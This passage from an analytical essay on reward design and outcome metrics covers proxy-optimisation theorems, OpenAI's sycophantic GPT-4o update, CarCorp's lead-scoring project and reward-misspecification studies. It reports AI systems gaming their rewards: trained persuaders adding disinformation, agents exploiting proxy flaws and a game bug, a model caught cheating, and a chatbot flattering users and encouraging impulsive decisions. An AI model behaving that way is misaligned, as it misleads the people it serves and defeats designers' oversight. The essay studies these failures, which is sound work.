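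Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the metric includes, so it would not have settled.

This isn't always a disaster, since the person may gain more from the other attributes than they lose. In the example, the true value fell by about 18%. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up below any level of well-being one cares to name:

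- For every level of well-being, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for the damage to outweigh everything gained elsewhere.

The guarantee in the first condition also holds in reverse. Without compactness, some incomplete objective would at least occasionally keep the person at or above a certain level. The example fails the second condition because *c* can't fall below zero, so losing all of it leaves the person only 2 worse off. A guardrail limits the loss in the same way, by raising the minimum.

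Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can easily measure only some of them. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Whichever two attributes the designer includes, the overall value to the designer ends up lower than it was at the start. The loss is limited, though. A system that maximises the sum of two attributes brings each to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. Pushing the other two below zero would leave less room for the included ones, because the squares of negative numbers are positive and count towards the limit of 100.

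The theorems concern what happens eventually, and the early results can be good. Suppose the system in the three-part example starts with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 10. Moving resources from *c* to *a* and *b* first raises the true value from 5.16 to 6, then lowers it to 4.90, while the proxy rises the whole time. A designer who checks the true value halfway would conclude that the metric works.

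Real training usually stops well before a system has pushed its metric as high as possible, and the qualities a metric omits don't always compete with the ones it measures. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether the omitted qualities get worse in practice.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, with two versions of each text. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who explained their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version that won more votes. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict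 the audience's thoughts.

The prompts told the models to be truthful, but the training rewarded only winning. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the texts for five problems. These are the results with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
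| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The trained models won more than half of the comparisons against the untrained versions, by margins from 0.5 percentage points (Qwen's sales pitches) to 7.5 (Qwen's social media posts). Across both training methods, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. One trained model wrote that a Garmin sports watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

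The headline figures make the effect look more consistent than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% increase in sales, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise was an increase from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

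The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much harder to dismiss. It went from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and the three checks agreed closely. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell while its posts became more popular, so greater popularity doesn't always come with more disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biographies. The models still became more persuasive, but the problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation rose on average, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the problem and the audience.

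They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the gains in persuasion weren't limited to simulated customers. This doesn't establish whether training on real customers would produce the same deception. Real customers can look things up and return a case that turns out not to be silicone, while the simulated ones, much like raters, judged only the text and never received a product.

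The checks for harm also depended on judgment. Human reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o missed 4 of the 10 posts they thought encouraged harmful behaviour. El and Zou chose to treat populist rhetoric as a problem because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they accepted that it can reflect genuine public feeling. A populist candidate's campaign manager might treat the same rhetoric as a goal.

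### Adding guardrails as harms appear

Designers can start with a short list of guardrails and add to it when something goes wrong, as Cursor did when Composer began to ask too many questions. Being able to revise the list is the best defence of outcome metrics against the theorems, which assume that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves argue for treating reward design as a continuing process.

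They prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement, but only under demanding conditions. At each update, the designer has to include in the objective the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. When *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 10, these are *a* and *b*, so the proxy that omits *c* is exactly right. When all three reach 4, they matter equally, and the designer has to stop the system or change its objective. To recognise this point, the designer has to keep measuring *c* and know what it is worth, even though it isn't in the objective.

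The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and must not interfere when they try to correct it. It must not be wasteful either, because if it might destroy a large amount of *c* to gain a tiny amount of *a*, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This would make omissions harmless, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

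Repeated correction can work well when designers already track the right quantities. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that adjusted an online marketplace's strategy over several rounds of live tests.

| Strategy | Change in GMV | Average change in four guardrail metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.123% | −0.405% |
| 2 | +2.566% | −0.343% |
| 3 | +2.902% | +0.198% |
| 4 | +3.253% | +0.166% |
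| 5 | +4.829% | +0.342% |

The early strategies raised sales but worsened the guardrail metrics, and the later ones improved both. *A/B Agent* also reports a fall of 0.211 percentage points in platform GMV, so some trade-offs remained. But the designers had chosen all four guardrails before the tests, so the result provides little evidence about harms that those guardrails didn't measure.

Even a harm that a guardrail tracks can build up if designers compare each update only with the version before it. Suppose a guardrail allows a fall of 1%, and 20 updates in a row each lower the metric by 0.5%. Every update passes, but the metric ends up almost 10% lower. Cursor's five-hour training cycle allows more than 30 updates in a week, so a decline like this could happen within days. Designers would catch it by comparing each version with a fixed starting point, if they keep the old version running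 for some users or have another reliable record of its performance.

Before a harm can be added to the list of guardrails, somebody has to notice it, find a way to measure it and persuade the company to accept a limit. Facebook's employees noticed a harm and measured it, but the company adopted a weaker version of their change after sessions fell. Noticing can be the hardest part, because the existing metrics may all look healthy. They did in 2025, when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT without a specific test for sycophancy.

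## How the judgment goes unnoticed

Before that release, some of OpenAI's testers had said that the new version felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its tests with users had gone well, then withdrew it within days. The test results were a reason to release the model, but OpenAI still had to decide to give them more weight than the testers' concerns.

People can overlook the judgment in choosing an outcome metric even when nobody conceals it. They may make the choice early and forget that there was an alternative, divide it among so many people that no one is responsible for it, or present it as a finding, as if it followed from the data.

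### From good leads to credit scores

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a case of forgetting and divided ownership from the inside. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company, and interviewed staff more than 50 times. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff turned this goal into something a model could predict in four steps:

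1. They disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and settled on whether the dealer could finance the person.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
3. Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, which left too little data for matching. The staff turned to credit scores, because these matter a great deal in loan approvals.
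4. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which differed from one supplier to another. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances. The analysts therefore reduced the ranges to two, above 500 and below.

The goal of finding better leads had become predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. The models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500. Free tax data didn't help, the team decided against paying for more data, and the company halted the project.

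The change from matching to a cut-off would have affected which borrowers could reach a dealer. With matching, almost everyone would have had some chance, but the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With the cut-off, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, though dealers might have considered some people above it whom they usually turned away. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics, and that cost, the available data and business needs had much more influence.

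By the end, a business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another. People have bad credit for thousands of reasons, he said, and most of them don't appear in the data. That explains well why the model couldn't predict the scores, but the team had started out trying to define a good lead. It had changed its target several times, each time to get around a practical obstacle, and the latest target had come to seem like the problem the team had set out to solve.

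Nobody at CarCorp decided that a person with a score of 480 shouldn't hear from a dealer. The manager chose the goal, the business team equated quality with financing, the data scientists ruled out matching, and the analysts set the cutoff score at 500. The dealers contributed by not sharing their decisions. Each step was reasonable given the one before it, so it is hard to say who should have objected, or when.

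This was a single project, and it failed before it could exclude anyone, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. It involved ordinary prediction, but choosing the target was much like choosing a reward, as it was with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

### How much evidence is enough

If CarCorp's model had worked better, somebody would have had to decide when it was accurate enough to use. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that a decision of this kind always takes a value judgment. Others had made the weaker point that scientists use their values to choose which problems to study, and critics had answered that this happens before the science starts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, placed the judgment inside the work:

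1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

His examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Anyone would want to be much surer about the drug. The calculation behind Cursor's 25% threshold for showing a code suggestion can put a number on the difference. If *G* is the gain from accepting a hypothesis that is true and *L* the loss from accepting one that is false, accepting it beats doing nothing when the probability *p* that it is true satisfies

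$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The scientist needs to be more than 50% sure if the loss equals the gain, as it might for belt buckles, and more than 99% sure if the loss is 99 times the gain. Data can help estimate *p*, but someone has to supply *G* and *L*.

Rudner considered the objection that scientists could simply report the probability and let others decide what to accept. He replied that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so scientists still have to make a judgment. His reply isn't very convincing, since it seldom matters whether a report gives 90% or 89%. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

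The objection matters less when a company is deciding whether to release a product. Its analysts can report estimates with their uncertainty, but the company must still either release the product or not. In practice, companies often use a conventional threshold instead of judging how much evidence each decision needs. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5%. A company that uses 5% for every test demands the same protection against a false positive whether the test concerns the colour of a button or the way a chatbot talks to people in distress. When its analysts report that a change "significantly improved" the metric, they present the result as a finding, and a reader can easily miss the choice of threshold.

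### Why organisations prefer rules

Experts might want to play down their own judgment when outsiders don't trust them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), the historian of science Theodore Porter restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly in this situation.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent representatives to hearings to attack its figures. The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams, counted benefits differently. When both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their methods gave contradictory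 results, and they fought over the project for more than a decade. To avoid more fights, the government pushed agencies towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. The engineers lost some of their discretion, but it became harder to accuse them of favouritism.

Something similar happened in American accounting in the 1920s and 1930s, when some of the profession's leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Regulators wanted standard categories instead and largely prevailed, but Porter writes that the appearance of routine calculation still conceals "many surreptitious acts of judgment".

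This explanation only partly fits a technology company. No regulator made OpenAI rely on A/B tests in 2025. But colleagues can also distrust each other, and a team that wants to release a product has little reason to defer to another team's taste. If both teams have accepted a metric in advance, they can use it to settle the argument.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

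The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are opinions and not an outcome metric, but the tests before the release also looked at how people used the model. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Someone who approved one change based on its own results would have seen no sign of this, so here too no one person held much of the responsibility.

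Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model with sets of questions, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experts and a small A/B test. OpenAI had decided which faults could block a release before this update existed. Safety evaluations could block one, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it.

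The model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers disliked its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, a launch it later called "the wrong call". The model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

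Six months later, a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave more detail about what had happened inside the company. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidates for the update, and staff called the winner HH. The main events are the same in both accounts, but some details differ.

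| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Warnings from staff | Some testers thought it felt slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
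| Cause | Several changes combined, with user feedback probably adding to the effect | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The return rates are a true outcome metric, and they favoured HH, according to four employees. OpenAI says it measures "usage patterns" in A/B tests but doesn't say whether they favoured HH in this one. If the employees are right, measuring people's behaviour would not have corrected the error in their stated preferences.

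Both accounts of the warnings could be true. Staff might have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as an objection in the formal testing, and OpenAI says it had talked about the risk for some time. The accounts conflict more clearly over the restored version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which supports the newspaper's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore accepted some flattery in exchange for those gains while correcting the mistake.

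### Whose evidence counted

OpenAI called the testers' warnings subjective, but a thumbs-up is subjective too. The users were the best judges of whether they enjoyed talking to the model, while the testers, who had studied the Model Spec, were judging whether it behaved as it should. By following the users, OpenAI decided that their enjoyment was better evidence of the model's fitness for release than the testers' unease.

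A calculation with made-up numbers suggests why this was a mistake. Imagine that one update in five is seriously sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, since people enjoy flattery. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. If users like an update and testers feel uneasy about it, the odds that it is sycophantic are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2} = \frac{9}{8}$$

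or about 53%. (This assumes that the testers' reactions don't otherwise depend on the users'.) From the testers' unease alone, the probability would be 43%. So the good A/B result makes the problem more likely, because sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests. OpenAI treated the result as a reason to worry less.

Rudner's question still needs an answer when the chance that the update is bad is 53%. With a 47% chance that it is fine, releasing it makes sense only if the loss from a bad release is less than about nine-tenths of the gain from a good one. Someone who expects to reverse a bad release within a day may think the loss is that small, but someone thinking of a user in a mental health crisis will not.

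The testers' warning looks better in hindsight than it may have looked in April. If they had felt uneasy about every update, good or bad, their unease would have been no evidence. But OpenAI's testers were describing answers they had already read, not forecasting what users would like. Companies have reason to be wary of experts' forecasts of that kind, since they are so often wrong.

### The case for explicit metrics

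A colleague can't do much with the remark that a model feels off, because it doesn't specify which answers are worse or by how much, and another tester might disagree. A reward signal, by contrast, has a weight that someone can look up, question and change. After users complained, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and soon suspected the feedback data.

Porter's history also supports using explicit numbers. Because the Corps of Engineers had to defend its calculations, the electricity companies could point out that it had ignored how demand for power varies over the day, and others could challenge its interest rates and freight forecasts. These critics seldom stopped a project, but they made it very hard for the Corps to rely on its own discretion.

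This protection works only for people who can see the numbers. OpenAI's staff could inspect the weights in GPT-4o's reward, but the public couldn't. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

Experts have their own biases, which are often harder to detect than a badly chosen weight. In *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss a welfare system that lets a few officials decide who is in need. Porter warns that the officials may favour people whose suffering is close to them, and that people who seem different would do especially badly. This can happen without ill will. Strict rules have faults, but they enforce "a kind of equality".

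The team that objected to HH had biases too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it had spent years changing ChatGPT's voice from a "prudent robot" to a warm, empathetic friend. Its members were well placed to notice excessive warmth, but they had also helped decide how much was normal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million people a week. It would be odd for one team's taste to set the default for all of them, but the A/B test had let a small sample of users set it.

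### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. Porter's theory would predict stricter rules from an organisation under attack. OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy, but it also promised to give its experts' impressions more influence.

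OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success and gives more weight to whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Two months later, an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that advertising had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", a finding that depends on somebody's decision about how to measure trust.

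In October 2025, between those two statements of aims, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including one to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal doesn't contradict the public statements, because someone can visit every day and leave after a minute. But daily visits had also favoured HH.

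OpenAI seems to have reduced the sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, cites the company's own figure that sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, as well as independent research that found later models safer in conversations about delusions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder reports that the company had struggled to contain the model's harmful effects on vulnerable users, and that the model had been credited with large increases in daily users.

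On a March 2026 podcast, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley said that the true measure of success is whether ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals, which vary so much that there isn't one thing to optimise. When the host asked him to divide 100 points among his metrics, he put them all on long-term retention. He explained that if enough people are still coming back after three months, "that means you're really solving their problems".

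It is often fair to infer that people return to a product because it helps them, but that is still a judgment. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more. But a retention figure counts them as successes in either case.

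## Whether metric designers face the same capability gap as raters

A designer who rewards a chatbot for bringing people back can foresee that it might make lonely people dependent on it. That takes little imagination. But a system that is much better than its designers at bringing people back may find a method that none of them would have thought of. This suggests an argument that designers end up no better off than raters:

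1. A good metric has to keep tracking what people want under whatever strategies the trained system finds.
2. Foreseeing those strategies takes ability comparable to the system's.
3. Designers lack that ability once the system surpasses them.
4. From then on they can't tell whether a metric is good, just as raters can't tell whether an answer is good.

Silver and Sutton recommend outcome metrics because they can lead AI to strategies that people would have missed. If the argument is sound, it weakens the case for outcome metrics most where such strategies are the main benefit. Each of the argument's premises is partly true.

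### Stronger systems and flawed metrics

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Seemingly natural ways of simplifying a reward often produce a hackable proxy, and the paper concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. But a hackable proxy does harm only if training finds such a change, which depends partly on how capable the system is.

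*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four simulations, in which agents steered cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic and played the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers defined a true reward and one or more deliberately flawed proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward, using neural networks whose size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

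| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

The average-speed proxy failed with large networks. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly, but large networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten cars all travel at 50 km/h when the tenth one merges. If it stops instead, the other nine travel at 60 km/h, so the average rises to 54 km/h even though the tenth driver is stranded.

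In four of the five failures, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A designer who had tested the metric on a smaller network would have seen nothing wrong. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward wouldn't have been a reliable safeguard either, because Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most cases, including some in which training on the proxy did harm.

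The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real metrics fail. The study is mostly of historical interest because its agents were small and narrow by present standards, but one result is still relevant. In Riverraid, a proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug, not planted by the researchers, that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

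Current models find such loopholes too. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than other public models, but the models differ in many ways besides capability, so this doesn't show that capability was the cause. Cursor's Composer, which made broken tool calls, is perhaps a better example because professionals designed its reward for a real product.

A metric only has to hold up against the strategies the system finds, so the same metric can be good enough for one model and fail with the next.

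### Stating the goal without foreseeing the route

Metric designers need to foresee a system's strategies only when the system can satisfy the metric without achieving the goal behind it. In chess, winning under the rules is the goal, so the people who settled those rules didn't need to foresee how AlphaZero would play, and they didn't.

Proof checkers offer the same protection for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 unsolved problems for AI systems, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The designers have to translate each problem correctly, but they don't have to anticipate any proof. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody leaves out "greater than 2", a system can refute the formal version by pointing to the number 2, and the checker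 will accept the refutation. Spotting that omission takes care, but far less ability than settling the conjecture.

Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had an AI system translate the other 18 and reviewed the results. However, it warns that its staff "are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist".

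The premise about comparable ability therefore fails where designers can state exactly what they want. Elsewhere, it may overestimate designers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards for an agent far less capable than they were, and most people still got the rewards wrong.

The agent was on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Thirty participants from four American universities, 17 of them PhD students, had an hour each to train it. All had studied or used reinforcement learning. They had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

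A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have worked, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 had a reward that was maximized by doing the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The reward was supposed to work in every layout, so 16 participants (53%) had failed to express the task.

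One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. This ranking looks sensible, but it makes never eating the best strategy when the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid. An agent lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It then earns about 10 by eating for around ten steps, until thirst returns, and loses 9 on the walk back. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns between 0.17 and 0.3 per step, depending on how long each bout of thirst lasts.

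Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participants were judging individual moments, much as raters judge single outputs, although the agent would maximise total reward.

Trial and error didn't reliably correct this. Participants tried about four different rewards each. Of the 22 who tried more than one and ended with a reward that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier version that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of these cases may be luck, because there were several rewards and three algorithms to compare, and the threshold for "clearly better" was a lenient four extra steps without hunger out of 200. But luck can't explain cases like that of one participant whose earlier reward had produced about 28 such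 steps per episode with one of the algorithms and whose final reward produced practically none.

The participants had only an hour, and the bonus for doing well was only $10. As with the readers in Wen's experiment, these conditions made mistakes more likely. The study shows that designing a reward can be hard even when the system is simple, but not how well a team would do with six months.

### Experts with time and colleagues

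FrontierMath gives a better idea of what happens when designers have plenty of time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the result with the answer key.

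In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and that a thorough human review would follow. On 12 June, it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. It had therefore found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The share was slightly lower among the hardest problems (19 of 50) than among the rest (128 of 300), though errors in the hardest ones may also be harder to find.

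This was a test, not a training reward, but developers could train on questions of the same kind. An error in the answer key would penalise correct work every time the question came up. OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks found similar faults. In both cases the designers were competent, took their time and had others check their work.

The correction also counts against the premise that designers are helpless once a system surpasses them. Epoch AI's staff could start from the errors the models flagged, and checking a suspected error is usually easier than finding it, so they didn't have to out-think the models. Models can also expose errors without being asked to. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff evaluating versions of GPT-5.2 came across two faulty problems for which some of the models should have received credit.

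Checking can still be slow and expensive. Scientific American reports on First Proof, a project that gave AI systems problems from many areas of mathematics and paid experts to grade the proofs. The graders spent two days in intensive review, which was quick for mathematics, where reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. A training run might produce thousands of proofs in two days.

### If designers knew everything that happened

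Designing a metric takes at least three abilities, though the argument treats it as one. Designers need to know what they want, foresee how a system will pursue their chosen proxy, and recognise afterwards that something has gone wrong. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another.

To help separate them, suppose that after training the designer receives a true and full description, in plain language, of everything the system did and what came of it.

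A designer who reads that the average speed rose because one car is still sitting on the slip road will object immediately. She knew what she wanted and can recognise failure, but she didn't foresee this way of raising the average. She can now change the metric.

The insulin simulation is a less clear case. Larger networks gave the patient more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward by the patient's expected costs. At the prices they used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A designer who read the full description might well prefer the larger network's treatment, since most people would pay something to avoid a medical emergency. Even when she understands what happened, she still has to decide which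 outcome she wants.

There are also results the designer can't assess at all. Suppose a system that manages farmland raises wheat yields partly by changing which fungi live in the soil. Even if the description accurately lists what happened to each of several hundred species, an agronomist may have no idea whether the soil will be better or worse in twenty years. Like the rater, she can't judge the work, and knowing that yields rose doesn't help her.

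In the best-documented metric failures, designers objected to the results once they learned of them. The makers of the hospital algorithm changed its target after they learned how ill the Black patients were, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. These cases are weak evidence that designers mostly lack foresight and seldom lack judgment, because people write case studies only about failures that somebody recognised, which excludes any that nobody can assess.

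Real designers also never receive the full description. They get dashboards, complaints and a sample of outputs, so they can miss a failure they would easily have recognised if they had seen it. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the search for such failures by comparing each new agent's actions with those of an older agent that people trusted. They tested three detectors on five tasks. In the best cases, a detector gave a harmful agent a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one about 89% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task.

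### Preferences that people can't put into words

People may know what they want but be unable to write it down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences falls outside the criteria that anyone can state. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields (coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour) and 317 million judgments that people had made about them in the ordinary course of things, such as upvotes, citations, prizes and decisions to publish.

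For each of 42 tasks, three kinds of model predicted which texts people had preferred. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as "compares to appropriate baselines", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the preferences, without being limited to stated criteria.

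They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above one that people didn't prefer, for which guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on stories written for a Reddit forum, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the directly trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 57\%$$

Spangher and colleagues report shares of at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review, though shares for individual tasks could be lower. Program checks alone captured much less, as little as 13% on some tasks. On a mathematics question site, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept.

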